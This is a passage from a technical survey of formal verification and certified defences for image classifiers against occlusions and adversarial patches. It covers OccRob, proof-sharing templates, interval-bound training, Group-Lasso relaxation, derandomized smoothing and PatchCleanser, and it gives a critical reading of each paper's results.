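where m_k is the sum of the weights inside the window and q_k contains everything else. If m_k isn't zero, the line crosses zero once, at the breakpoint c = −q_k/m_k. Between two neighbouring breakpoints no first-layer unit changes its output. The later layers receive only these outputs, so nothing in the network changes there, including the label. With N units in the first layer there are at most N breakpoints and N + 1 stretches between and beyond them, and one run of the classifier settles each stretch.

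In Goyal and Dutta's example, a 2 by 2 window covers the last four pixels of a six-pixel picture, and the two first-layer units receive 2c + 2 and 2c + 3. The breakpoints are −1 and −1.5. Their algorithm tests both, and also −1.6 to represent all values below −1.5. These three values are enough here because both slopes are positive. A unit with a positive slope already outputs +1 at its breakpoint, so the breakpoint behaves like the values just above it.

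The algorithm can give a wrong answer when the slope is negative. For example, a 1 by 1 window covers a black pixel, and the label is the output of a single unit with input 0.5 − c, where c is the pixel's value. The original pixel has c = 0, so the input is 0.5 and the label is +1. The algorithm tests the breakpoint c = 0.5, where the input is 0, and then c = 0.4. Both give the label +1, so it returns "robust". But every c above 0.5 gives a negative input and the label −1, so a white pixel is a counterexample.

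The published algorithm can be corrected by also testing a point inside every gap between breakpoints, including the gaps at either end of the permitted range. The breakpoints must still be tested. If one unit receives c − 0.5 and another 0.5 − c, both output +1 only at c = 0.5 exactly, and a unit in the next layer can respond to that combination alone. The corrected algorithm needs at most 2N + 1 runs per position, so the polynomial-time theorem still holds. For stored pictures, testing all 256 grey levels is often simpler. A network with 500 first-layer units could need 1,001 runs per position with breakpoints, while testing every grey level takes 256.

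The same shortcut doesn't work for ReLU networks. Between two breakpoints, a ReLU's output can still rise or fall with c, so units in later layers can cross zero at new points. This can multiply the number of stretches from layer to layer.

Goyal and Dutta show that finding a counterexample is NP-complete for binarized networks when each pixel in the window may take its own value. They translate the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true, into an occlusion problem. Each pixel stands for one variable, which is true if the pixel's value is at least 127.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. Units with suitable weights then evaluate the formula. For example, sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2) is −1 only if all three inputs are −1, so it acts as a logical "or". The network outputs −1 on the original picture and +1 on any content that satisfies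 the formula, so finding a counterexample means finding values that satisfy the formula.

In this construction, however, the window covers the entire picture, so a formula with a thousand variables needs a window of a thousand pixels. The proof therefore does not show that small windows of a fixed size are hard to check, and for stored pictures they can't be hard in this sense unless P = NP. The number of possible contents of a 3 by 3 window with 256 levels is enormous, but it stays the same however large the picture or the network becomes, so trying them all at every position takes polynomial time.

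The same conclusion holds for a binarized network with continuous pixel values. Each first-layer unit divides the nine-dimensional space of window contents in two, and the number of regions grows roughly as N^9 for N units. With 100 units there are at most about 2.1 × 10^12 regions, not counting contents exactly on a boundary. This is far fewer than the 2^100 output combinations that 100 unrelated units could have, but still a lot to check for one position. Complexity theory therefore does not tell us how much computation small windows need in practice, so we have to measure it.

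### Letting the verifier choose the position

A verifier can treat the window's position as one more unknown instead of looping over positions. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this by placing extra layers in front of the classifier. These layers take the window's left edge a, top edge b, width w and height h as inputs and output the occluded picture. Any verifier for ReLU networks can then search over a and b.

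The layers first work out which columns the window covers. For column i they compute

u_i = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − i) − ReLU(i + 1 − a − w)).

With a = 3 and w = 2, this gives 1 for columns 3 and 4 and 0 for all others. Each row j gets a value v_j in the same way. The pixel in column i and row j is inside the window if u_i and v_j are both 1. The next layer tests this with s = ReLU(u_i + v_j − 1). The last layer outputs x + s(μ − x), where x is the original pixel and μ is the colour of the occlusion. If the pixels in the window can vary individually, additional inputs carry a change of up to epsilon for each pixel.

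The formula also works for positions between pixels. At a = 3.5, the window covers column 4 fully and columns 3 and 5 by half, so a pixel of 0.6 in a half-covered column becomes 0.3 under a black occlusion. Such positions are realistic for camera pictures, where the edge of an object rarely lines up with the edge of a pixel. A position-by-position check with full-range values can cover these cases with a slightly larger window. A 2 by 2 occlusion between pixels touches at most 3 by 3 pixels and leaves their values between 0 and 1, so a full-range 3 by 3 window contains it.

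However, for a 28 by 28 picture, the description of the layers adds up to 952 extra ReLUs even for a single colour, and many of them are unstable while the position is not fixed. Guo and colleagues therefore divide the range of positions into smaller rectangles and verify each separately, which brings the method closer to looping over positions. In their tests, splitting the range made verification up to eight times faster on robust pictures and up to 24 times faster on the others. Checking the most likely wrong labels first gave a further speedup of up to five times on pictures with counterexamples.

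The experiments covered six fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, three for MNIST and three for seven classes of German traffic signs. They used Marabou, a complete verifier, with a limit of 60 seconds per query on a 32-core machine, and took the first 30 pictures for each network. The table shows how many pictures the two medium-sized networks passed when every pixel in the window could change by up to epsilon.

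| Epsilon | Digits, 2 by 2 | Digits, 5 by 5 | Signs, 2 by 2 | Signs, 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 13 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| 0.10 | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 13 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| 0.20 | 26 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 11 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| 0.30 | 26 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 10 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| 0.40 | 24 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 7 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

Checking a robust digit took about two minutes with the 2 by 2 window and up to 340 seconds on average with the 5 by 5 window. Digits with counterexamples took between 12 and 97 seconds. Even at epsilon = 1.0, which lets a pixel take any value, the check with the 2 by 2 window found counterexamples for only seven of 30 digits with the smallest network and five with the largest.

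On the largest MNIST network, with a 5 by 5 window and epsilon = 0.5, 23% of the queries timed out. Yet Guo and colleagues list 13 digits as robust and 17 as non-robust, leaving none undecided. Both figures can be right only if every query that timed out belonged to a digit for which another query found a counterexample. Guo and colleagues don't say whether this was so.

They also compared OccRob with a direct translation of the problem into logical constraints, this time for occlusions of a single colour. OccRob was up to 30 times faster, and on the largest MNIST network 2.6% of its queries timed out, compared with 98% for the direct translation. Because the colour is constant in this encoding, a 2 by 2 occlusion at whole-pixel positions produces only 729 different pictures of a digit. Running the classifier on all of them takes a fraction of a second. OccRob took 99 seconds on average for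 the medium-sized network, and the only extra cases it covered were occlusions at positions between pixels.

Guo and colleagues also claim that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even with uniform occlusion. They show that it is a special case of a more general problem known to be NP-complete. This doesn't establish hardness, because a special case can be much easier than the general problem. They would have to show that every instance of a hard problem can be expressed as an occlusion problem. The claim may still be true for deep networks.

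The networks are tiny by 2026 standards, and general verifiers have improved a great deal since. OccRob is now mainly interesting for its construction, which allows any newer verifier to replace Marabou.

### Pixels that change together

Extra layers are also useful at a single position when the pixels in the window don't vary independently. In uniform occlusion, every pixel in the window has the same colour c. If each of the 25 pixels in a 5 by 5 window had its own interval, the verifier might find a "counterexample" with 25 different greys, which isn't a uniform occlusion. A layer that copies c into all 25 pixels keeps them equal, so the verifier has only one input to vary.

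Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, generalise this approach to linear changes, such as those made by filtering, whether or not they treat all input positions alike. For example, the formula x′ = (1 − t)·x + t·Bx gradually blurs a picture x as t runs from 0 to 1, where Bx is the fully blurred picture. All pixels depend on t alone. The tool, VeriS, writes such changes as a small network in front of the classifier, so existing verifiers need only handle intervals. It also converts complex operations into standard ones, which speeds up the proofs.

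Duong and colleagues tried VeriS on 5,508 problems from image classification, audio processing and healthcare, and it verified 78% of them. That figure is weak evidence about windows, since it pools three fields and many kinds of change. It also doesn't separate the remaining 22% into refuted and undecided problems.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified a network under local occlusion with even fewer free numbers. The network is a keypoint detector rather than a classifier. It locates 23 fixed points on a parked aeroplane, from which another program calculates the aeroplane's position and orientation. For each point it produces a heatmap, a grid of scores whose maximum marks the location. It has about 657,000 parameters and takes colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels.

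To simulate occlusion, they pasted pictures of people and vehicles onto 200 photographs, one object per copy. Each perturbation set consists of all blends of the original with one to four altered copies,

x′ = ω₀x₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ω_m x_m,

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. With one copy, the set contains only pictures in which the object fades in at a fixed place. With four copies there are four free numbers. A proof doesn't cover the same object one pixel further to the left, or in a different colour, so this is a much smaller set than a window of free pixels. The pasted objects measured up to 150 pixels in photographs of 1,920 by 1,200. If the whole photograph shrinks to 64 by 64, such an object covers about 5 by 8 pixels, and a full-range window of that size would have 120 free inputs.

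The detector passes if the errors of all 23 points together stay within limits derived from a tolerance for the aeroplane's position and orientation. The wider tolerance in the table allows 10 degrees of rotation about each axis and displacements of 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. The stricter one allows a tenth of these amounts. Luo and Liu also drew 100 random blends from each set and counted the photographs for which all 100 passed. The figures are for sets with four altered copies.

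| Objects | Tolerance | Proved | Passed 100 random blends | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the aeroplane | Wide | 97.0% | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Overlapping it | Wide | 51.6% | 100% | 231 seconds |
| Beside the aeroplane | Strict | 7.2% | 90.7% | 19 seconds |
| Overlapping it | Strict | 1.9% | 67.9% | 151 seconds |

With one altered copy, the verifier proved 95.4% of the overlapping cases at the wide tolerance. The method is incomplete, so the drop to 51.6% with four copies does not necessarily mean that the detector is fragile. The method searches an enlarged set of heatmaps for a forbidden combination of locations, and a combination it finds there may not correspond to any real picture. The true share of robust photographs lies between the proved share and the share that passed the random blends, a gap of 66 percentage points in the last row.

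The object's position also affects how much computation is needed. Before solving the final problem, Luo and Liu discard every location whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other location. At the wide tolerance and with four copies, this reduced about 94,200 yes-or-no variables to 53 on average when the objects stood beside the aeroplane, but only to 818 when they overlapped it. A window check on a classifier would probably also finish quickly over the background and spend most of its computing time on the few positions that cover the object.

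Verified rates from different experiments are hard to compare even for the same method. Luo and Liu ran an earlier method, which checks each keypoint separately, on cases with objects beside the aeroplane. It proved between 47.5% and 53.0% of them at the wide tolerance, and none at half that tolerance or less. The method's original evaluation, *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), reported a rate of 93.5% for such objects, with a mean time of 314 seconds.

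## Covering many positions with fewer proofs

Two neighbouring 5 by 5 windows share 20 of their 25 pixels, so checking them separately repeats much of the work. Some methods avoid part of this repetition by reusing a proof from a hidden layer or by merging the bounds of neighbouring windows. Others include the choice of position in a single optimisation problem.

### Reusing a proof from a hidden layer

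Bound propagation encloses the possible values after each layer in a box, which is one interval per unit. Once a verifier has proved that every point in some large box after layer 2 leads to the right label, any window whose own box lies inside it needs no further work. Researchers call the large box a template and have used the technique since 2021. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, describe the usual steps:

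1. Search for the largest epsilon at which the verifier can still prove the label when every pixel may change by up to epsilon.
2. Take the box that this proof produced after layer k. Widen its intervals step by step, as long as the remaining layers still yield a proof, and store the result as a template.
3. For each window position, compute the bounds only as far as layer k.
4. If every interval lies inside the matching interval of the template, record the position as proved. Otherwise, continue through the remaining layers as usual.

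For example, suppose a template allows one unit, a, to lie between 1 and 3 and another, b, between 0 and 2, and the remaining layers compute the margin a − 0.4b. The lowest margin in the template is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is positive, so the template is valid. A window that gives a in [1.4, 2.1] and b in [0.3, 1.8] fits inside the template, which takes four comparisons to check. A window that gives a in [0.9, 1.5] and b in [0.2, 0.5] doesn't fit because 0.9 is below 1, although its margin is at least 0.7. The verifier has to finish that proof in the ordinary way, so a failed match adds time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

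A template built from faint noise can cover a window with full-range pixels because the two can produce similar ranges of values after the first layer, even though most of the window's pictures lie far outside the noise's perturbation set. In the previous section's example, 25 free pixels and noise of 8/255 on the whole picture could move a first-layer unit almost equally far. Templates built from noise in separate regions of the picture match more windows than a single template for the whole picture.

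Das and colleagues estimate the gain with a simple model. Suppose all L layers take equally long, and a share ρ of the positions matches a template after layer k. Each match saves (L − k)/L of a full proof, so

speed-up = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ·(L − k)/L).

The overhead is the computation spent on building and comparing templates, per position and as a fraction of a full proof. For example, a seven-layer network might be checked with templates after layer 2 at all 576 positions of a 5 by 5 window on an MNIST digit. If building the templates takes as much computation as 40 full proofs and each comparison takes 1% of one, the overhead is 40/576 + 0.01 = 0.079. The check then runs about twice as fast as it would without templates if 80% of positions match, but slightly slower if 10% match. Even if every position matched and there were no overhead, the speed-up would be 7/2 = 3.5, because every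 window must still pass through the first two layers.

Whether templates are worthwhile therefore depends on the match rate. According to Das and colleagues, earlier studies found significant gains for patches, typically with a few hundred proofs per picture and at most four templates. They studied 12 fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, trained in different ways. Match rates varied widely, and the templates sometimes slowed verification down.

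Das and colleagues trace the variation to unstable units, the ReLUs that may be either on or off. A unit that is unstable for one window is also unstable for any template covering that window, because the template's interval is at least as wide. Suppose ten windows each have 15 unstable units, and no two windows share any. A template for all ten then has at least 150 unstable units. Each unstable unit loosens the later bounds, so the proof for the template will probably fail even though each window would pass easily on its own. Templates work best when the same units stay stable at every position, and Das and colleagues consider a speed-up unlikely when few units do.

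Their tool, FastCert, tries a small sample of queries in advance, then picks the layers for the templates or decides not to use any. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method, and it saved seven hours in total. This speedup was measured on checks of scattered pixels, not windows, using covering designs, which a later section explains. Because the earlier method also used templates, the speedup doesn't measure how much faster shared proofs are than separate ones.

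### Interval bounds over all positions

An older approach was to train the network so that very cheap proofs succeed. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, published what Xiang and colleagues call the first certifiably robust defence against patches. It uses plain interval bounds and full-range windows. At each position, the bounds yield a lowest possible margin against each rival class j, and the picture's overall bound is the worst of these over all positions:

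bound_j = min over p in P of bound_j(p).

The picture passes if this number is not negative for any rival. Chiang and colleagues also replace the ordinary scores in the training loss with these numbers, so training raises the worst bound directly.

This takes a lot of computation because a 5 by 5 window has 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 picture and training goes through the collection 200 times, so each picture needs about 157,000 bound computations. Chiang and colleagues therefore tried using only a few positions at a time. One method drew them at random. The other trained a second network to predict the bound at every position, then drew one position per class, favouring those with low predictions. The second network helps because, with ten classes, at most ten positions are needed at any moment to determine all the worst bounds.

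The table gives the certified accuracy, averaged over three small networks, with the training time in hours on one graphics processor in brackets.

| Positions used in training | MNIST, 2 by 2 | MNIST, 5 by 5 | CIFAR-10, 2 by 2 | CIFAR-10, 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.5% (37) | 60.4% (34) | 39.9% (56) | 22.0% (46) |
| 10 at random | 87.7% (0.3) | 49.6% (0.3) | 35.6% (0.8) | 18.6% (0.8) |
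| 10 with predictions | 88.9% (2.2) | 53.1% (2.6) | 36.0% (3.7) | 18.8% (3.7) |

(For MNIST with all positions, the summary in the paper lists only 9.3 and 8.4 hours. The detailed results average four times as much, apparently because the summary counts four processors as one.)

Sampling saves time only in training. The final check still covers every position, because a certificate based on ten sampled positions would not rule out an attack at any of the others. Chiang and colleagues found the time needed for the full check tolerable.

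The time saved can be used to train a larger network. With 20 positions per picture, a wider network reached 51.9% on CIFAR-10 for the 2 by 2 window and 30.3% for the 5 by 5 window. Training it on all positions would have taken about 15 days.

The defence works on small pictures, but it greatly lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. An attack with a 5 by 5 patch cut the accuracy of undefended MNIST networks from 98.5% to 3.3%. Defended networks kept 66.1% under the same attack, and their certified accuracy was 62.0%, so at most about 4% of the pictures were robust but could not be certified with interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 66.5% to 33.9%.

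In an appendix, Chiang and colleagues also tried merging positions, which they call bound pooling. After the first layer, each unit has one interval per window position. Pooling replaces the intervals of neighbouring positions with one that contains them all, so only one set of intervals per group has to pass through the rest of the network. If a unit lies in [0.8, 1.2] for one window and in [1.0, 1.6] for the next, its pooled interval is [0.8, 1.6].

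A pooled box also contains combinations that no single window can produce. Suppose the margin is 1.5 − a − b, where unit a can rise from 0 to 1 only if the window is on the left, and unit b only if it is on the right. Each window alone leaves a margin of at least 0.5, but the pooled bound is −0.5 because the box allows both units to reach 1 at once. Templates have the same problem when they must cover windows that affect different units.

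On a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST, pooling 4 by 4 blocks of positions cut the training time by about a third. Certified accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.9% for the 2 by 2 window, but from 59.7% to 38.3% for the 5 by 5 window. Training with predicted positions was several times faster and reached 53.2% for the 5 by 5 window. The final check again used every position separately, so these losses come from training with loose bounds. A verifier could still use pooling to reduce the number of proofs, by splitting a group of positions whenever its pooled proof fails, but Chiang and colleagues didn't test this.

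The method is now mainly of historical interest. Chiang and colleagues thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet, and Xiang and colleagues later wrote that its training takes a lot of computation and is unsuited to large models and high-resolution pictures.

### Making the position part of the problem

OccRob, described in the previous section, lets the verifier search over the window's coordinates. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, instead divide the picture into m groups of pixels that don't overlap, such as the cells of a 2 by 2 grid. Each group g has a variable G_g, which is 1 if the attacker may change the group and 0 if not. Let x_g be the altered pixels of the group and x*_g the original ones. The perturbation set consists of all pictures that satisfy

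‖x_g − x*_g‖₂ ≤ ε·G_g for every group g, and G_1 + … + G_m = k,

where ‖·‖₂ is the L2 distance. A group with G_g = 0 must keep its original values, and at most k groups can change.

The exact program searches this set for the picture that maximises the score of one rival class minus the score of the true class. It represents the ReLUs with yes-or-no variables, much as Tjeng and colleagues do, and keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. If the maximum is not positive, no permitted change can raise this rival's score above that of the true class. A full robustness proof must repeat this for every rival.

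Because the exact program needs a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU as well as for every group, Nakagawa and colleagues simplify the network's description. The output y and input z of a ReLU satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, so they collect the products of all pairs of variables in a matrix and treat each entry as a new variable, which makes all three conditions linear. A matrix from an actual run of the network has rank one (its rows are all multiples of a single row). Nakagawa and colleagues drop this condition because it is hard to enforce, and require only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a weaker property that all such matrices have.

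The result is a mixed-integer semidefinite program, or MISDP. It still models the choice of groups exactly but now only approximates the network, so it is incomplete. Nakagawa and colleagues compare their further simplifications with this program, not with the exact one.

Each simplification replaces the perturbation set with a larger one that needs no yes-or-no variables:

- Full-Group allows every group to change by up to ε.
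- The L2 relaxation allows any change with a total L2 distance of at most kε.
- Group-Lasso adds up the L2 distances of the individual groups and limits the sum to kε.

All three sets contain the original one. In any picture from the original set, each group has changed by at most ε, so the picture belongs to the Full-Group set. At most k groups have changed, so their distances add up to at most kε, and the picture also belongs to the Group-Lasso set. By the triangle inequality, the total L2 distance never exceeds the sum of the group distances, so the L2 set contains the whole Group-Lasso set and therefore the original set too. A proof for any of the three larger sets is also a proof for the original.

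The table shows how the sets differ when one group may change (k = 1), ε is 0.10, and only groups A and B have moved.

| Change in A | Change in B | Original set | Group-Lasso | L2 | Full-Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | No | No | No | Yes |

For k = 1, each set in the table contains the one to its left. The L2 relaxation is then the L2 ball of radius ε around the whole picture, which does not depend on the groups. Group-Lasso is as tight as a convex set can be, apart from the limits on pixel values, because it contains only weighted averages of permitted pictures. For instance, the second row is 60% of a picture in which A has changed by 0.10 and 40% of one in which B has changed by the same amount.

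Group-Lasso is looser than necessary for larger k. With k = 10, it includes pictures in which a single group changes by 10ε, which the original set excludes. Adding the Full-Group limit would rule out such pictures and keep the set convex, but Nakagawa and colleagues don't combine the two.

### Speed and tightness on 5 by 5 pictures

Nakagawa and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST digits shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, because full-size digits took too long. The networks had two hidden layers of 5 to 20 units each and classified only 44% to 53% of digits correctly. The MISDP took 6.6 seconds with the smallest network and 116 seconds with the largest. Group-Lasso took 0.04 and 0.08 seconds on the same two networks, and each of the three relaxations took less than 3% of the MISDP's time.

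On one network with ten units per layer, the maxima that the programs found at ε = 0.1, averaged over 50 pictures, rose by 0.34% with Group-Lasso, 20.76% with the L2 relaxation and 92.82% with Full-Group. It clearly helps to keep the groups, at least on pictures this small.

The running-time comparison is less impressive than it looks because the MISDP is a slow way to handle a single patch. The paper's grouping rule divides a 5 by 5 picture into four 2 by 2 cells and one group of nine leftover pixels. A verifier could solve one continuous problem for each of these five groups instead of using yes-or-no variables. Nakagawa and colleagues do not time this approach, but if each problem took as long as the Group-Lasso problem, the largest network would need about 0.4 seconds in total instead of 116.

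They justify the single program by stating that the computation needed to try all locations grows exponentially with the number of locations. For one patch, though, it grows only linearly. The argument is much stronger for several patches at once, since there are about 1.8 × 10^16 ways to choose ten cells from the 196 on a full-size digit.

### What the 91% verification rate covers

The main result uses full-size digits divided into four-pixel groups, with one group allowed to change. Nakagawa and colleagues tested two fully connected networks, one with two hidden layers of 20 units and the other with three hidden layers of 100. They tested an ordinary version of each network and a version trained on PGD attacks. They compared their relaxations with mixed-integer programming (MILP), linear bound propagation (CROWN), and a less computationally demanding mix of linear and interval bounds (CROWN-IBP).

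| Method | 2 × 20 units, ordinary, ε = 0.02 | 2 × 20 units, PGD-trained, ε = 0.10 | 3 × 100 units, ordinary, ε = 0.02 | 3 × 100 units, PGD-trained, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Lasso | 86% | 91% | 69% | 69% |
| L2 | 86% | 70% | 59% | 69% |
| Full-Group | 83% | 70% | 59% | 21% |
| MILP | 80% | 70% | 84% | 0% |
| CROWN | 79% | 47% | 84% | 4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 77% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The 91% is the share of 100 test pictures for which the proof rules out one specified rival class. It isn't comparable to certified accuracy, which requires a correct label and a proof that rules out all nine rival classes. The permitted change is also faint. An L2 distance of 0.10 lets one pixel change by 0.10 or all four by 0.05 each, whereas painting a black 2 by 2 cell white is a distance of 2. A sticker would normally change the pixels by far more than the permitted 0.10.

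Group-Lasso compares less favourably in the other columns. It does no better than the whole-picture L2 ball in two of the four, and on the larger ordinary network it verifies 69%, while MILP and CROWN verify 84%.

The older methods also seem to have had a harder task. Nakagawa and colleagues describe them as L_p-norm methods that spread changes over the whole picture, but don't state which norm or radius they used. They probably used an L-infinity perturbation with the same ε, because that is the usual setting for these tools and the values of ε are typical of it. This would allow every change that the other perturbations in the table allow, since no pixel can change by more than the L2 limit for its group. At ε = 0.10, it would allow a total L2 distance of 2.8 on a digit, 28 times the limit for the patch.

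The MILP result supports this reading. MILP is complete, so on the same perturbation set it could do worse than an incomplete method only by running out of time. If it was run on the larger set, its 70% may be the share of pictures that withstand noise everywhere, which is a poor measure of how well it handles patches. In that case, CROWN's 84% is a stronger result than Group-Lasso's 69%, because CROWN's proofs cover every patch in the grid and many other perturbations.

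Nakagawa and colleagues found that the bound averaged −1.69 for pictures that only Group-Lasso verified and −10.94 for those that all methods verified. A negative bound means that the rival class loses. They conclude that the older methods give loose bounds on pictures with small margins. But a larger perturbation set is also most likely to contain a counterexample when the margin is small. Running CROWN or MILP separately on each of the 196 cells would have distinguished between the two explanations.

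The grid leaves the gap that follows from the stride rule, since most 2 by 2 patches straddle several cells. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed partition may not capture patches of arbitrary shape. The L2 relaxation doesn't have this problem, because an L2 ball over the whole picture contains any patch change within its radius, wherever the patch is. So where the L2 proof ties with Group-Lasso, it is more useful.

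With a larger k, Group-Lasso can cover patches that straddle cells. A 2 by 2 patch touches at most four cells, and the distances in four cells add up to at most twice the total L2 distance. A Group-Lasso proof with k = 2 therefore covers every 2 by 2 patch with a distance of up to ε. The same holds for 3 by 3 patches, which also touch at most four cells when each cell is 2 by 2 pixels.

Nakagawa and colleagues ran the smaller network with k = 10. On the PGD-trained version, Group-Lasso verified 80% of the pictures, Full-Group 70% and the L2 relaxation 66%. With ε = 0.10, the distances may now add up to 1.0, so the 80% covers 2 by 2 patches at all 729 positions with an L2 distance of up to 0.5. This is a better result for patches than the 91%, but it still applies to only one rival class.

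Nakagawa and colleagues overstate their method's novelty when they call it the first formal verification framework specialised for patch attacks. Chiang and colleagues had certified networks against patches at every position six years earlier. Nakagawa and colleagues cite that work but class it as a defence, and they do not cite the research since 2021 that applied shared proofs to patches, or OccRob, which made the position a variable in 2023. A narrower claim, that nobody had previously described patches to a verifier as a choice among groups of pixels, is consistent with all of this earlier work.

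## Classifiers designed so that every patch position can be checked

Verifiers take a finished classifier and search the possible contents of each window. Researchers can instead design the classifier so that a window can influence only a known number of its intermediate results. A proof then takes a fixed number of runs of the network and some counting, with no analysis of its ReLUs. Researchers have used this approach to certify thousands of 224 by 224 photographs against 32 by 32 pixel patches with any content. A colour patch of that size has 3,072 free values, as many as an entire CIFAR picture.

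### Voting over narrow bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, train a network to classify a picture from a single vertical band. All pixels outside the band get a "no data" value that differs from every real colour. On a picture with 32 columns, the band can start at any column, and a band that runs past the right edge continues at the left. The network classifies all 32 versions, and the class with the most votes becomes the label.

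Suppose the bands are b columns wide and a patch occupies columns c to c + m − 1. A band that starts at column a touches the patch only if it starts no later than the patch's last column and ends no earlier than its first. This means that

c − b + 1 ≤ a ≤ c + m − 1.

The range contains m + b − 1 whole numbers, so the patch touches at most m + b − 1 bands. For every other band, the network receives the same input as before, so its vote stays the same. At worst, each touched band moves one vote from the leading class to a rival, which shortens the lead by two. A lead of more than 2(m + b − 1) votes therefore proves that no patch of this width can change the label.

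With 32 columns, bands of width 4 and a patch of width 5, the patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so the lead must be more than 16 votes. If "cat" gets 25 votes and "dog" gets 7, the worst patch still leaves "cat" ahead by 17 to 15. If the votes are 24 to 8, a patch could force a tie. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class that comes first in the label list, so a lead of exactly 16 is enough against classes further down.

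The argument doesn't depend on the patch's height, so the proof covers any change within five neighbouring columns, even one that spans the full height of the picture.

Earlier smoothing methods had too many possible pixel selections to try them all, so they estimated the votes from a random sample, and their guarantees held only with high probability. With 32 bands, sampling is unnecessary, which is why the method is called "derandomized" smoothing.

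Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks. On a 32 by 32 picture, a 5 by 5 patch touches (5 + 12 − 1)² = 256 of the 1,024 possible 12 by 12 blocks. This is a quarter, the same share as for bands of width 4, and a block contains slightly more pixels than a band (144 compared with 128). But in their MNIST experiments, the network was much more accurate with bands than with blocks of similar size, and bands gave the higher certified accuracy.

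For 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the method reached a certified accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 30.3% for the interval-bound training of Chiang and colleagues. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was also higher, at 83.8% compared with 47.8%. On MNIST, interval bounds did better, with a certified accuracy of 60.4% compared with 52.4%. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of pictures against 42 by 42 patches, and accuracy on unaltered pictures was 44.6%. A narrow strip of a photograph often contains too little information to tell 1,000 classes apart.

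Other defences restrict the network's receptive fields, the areas of the picture that its features, or intermediate values, each depend on. If each feature depends on a 17 by 17 area and neighbouring areas start 8 pixels apart, a 224 by 224 picture has 26 × 26 = 676 feature positions. By the same counting argument, a 32 by 32 patch touches at most 6 × 6 = 36 of them. Unlike a vote, a feature can be very large, so the defence must also limit how much the touched features contribute to the result. PatchGuard and BagCert work this way. They need only one run of the network per picture, but small receptive fields limit their accuracy for the same reason that narrow bands do.

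### Hiding the patch with masks

PatchCleanser, the masking defence by Xiang and colleagues, works with any image classifier. Masks of side p + s − 1 placed at stride s are enough to hide any p by p patch, wherever it appears, by the stride rule for windows. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, a 6 by 6 grid of masks requires a stride of 33 and masks of 64 by 64 pixels.

The defended classifier then works as follows:

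1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one, and classify the picture again with every possible second mask added. If the label stays the same throughout, return it.
3. If no label passes step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

To certify an unaltered picture, Xiang and colleagues check that the network gives the correct label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 666 runs, 630 with two different masks and 36 with the same mask twice.

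To see why passing this test is a proof, suppose that a picture of a dog has passed and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one mask, M, hides the whole patch. Under M, the altered picture is identical to the original under M, so the network answers "dog", whatever second mask is added. The defended classifier can't return a wrong label at any step:

- In step 1, the labels can't all be wrong, because M gives "dog".
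- In step 2, suppose some other mask gives "cat". Adding M as the second mask hides the patch. The picture is now the original under two masks, so the network answers "dog". The label "cat" has changed and fails the test.
- Step 3 could return "cat" only if "cat" were the most common label. But then M would be one of the masks examined in step 2, where "dog" passes, so the classifier would already have returned "dog".

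These 666 runs cover all 37,249 positions of a 32 by 32 patch, whatever the patch contains. The proof assumes only that the network gives the same answer to the same input. Failing the test doesn't produce a counterexample. A picture that fails is undecided, because the network may misclassify it with two large holes in it even though no patch could fool the defended classifier.

### When a mask hides the object

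The masks have to be larger than the patch, which can make the test much harder than the attack. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) considers a 5 by 5 patch on 32 by 32 pictures of German traffic signs. Each of the 36 masks measures 9 by 9, so a pair can hide 162 pixels, while the patch covers 25.

They tried a small network on these pictures and a larger one on 128 by 128 pictures, with the patch scaled up to match. The small network classified 97.9% of unaltered signs correctly and the larger one 99.2%, but PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the 2,000 test pictures. The small network misclassified about 3% of signs with a single mask at the border, but 50% to 59% with any one of the four masks over the centre. A speed limit of 30 looks the same as one of 50 or 80 once the digits are hidden,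 and none of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified.

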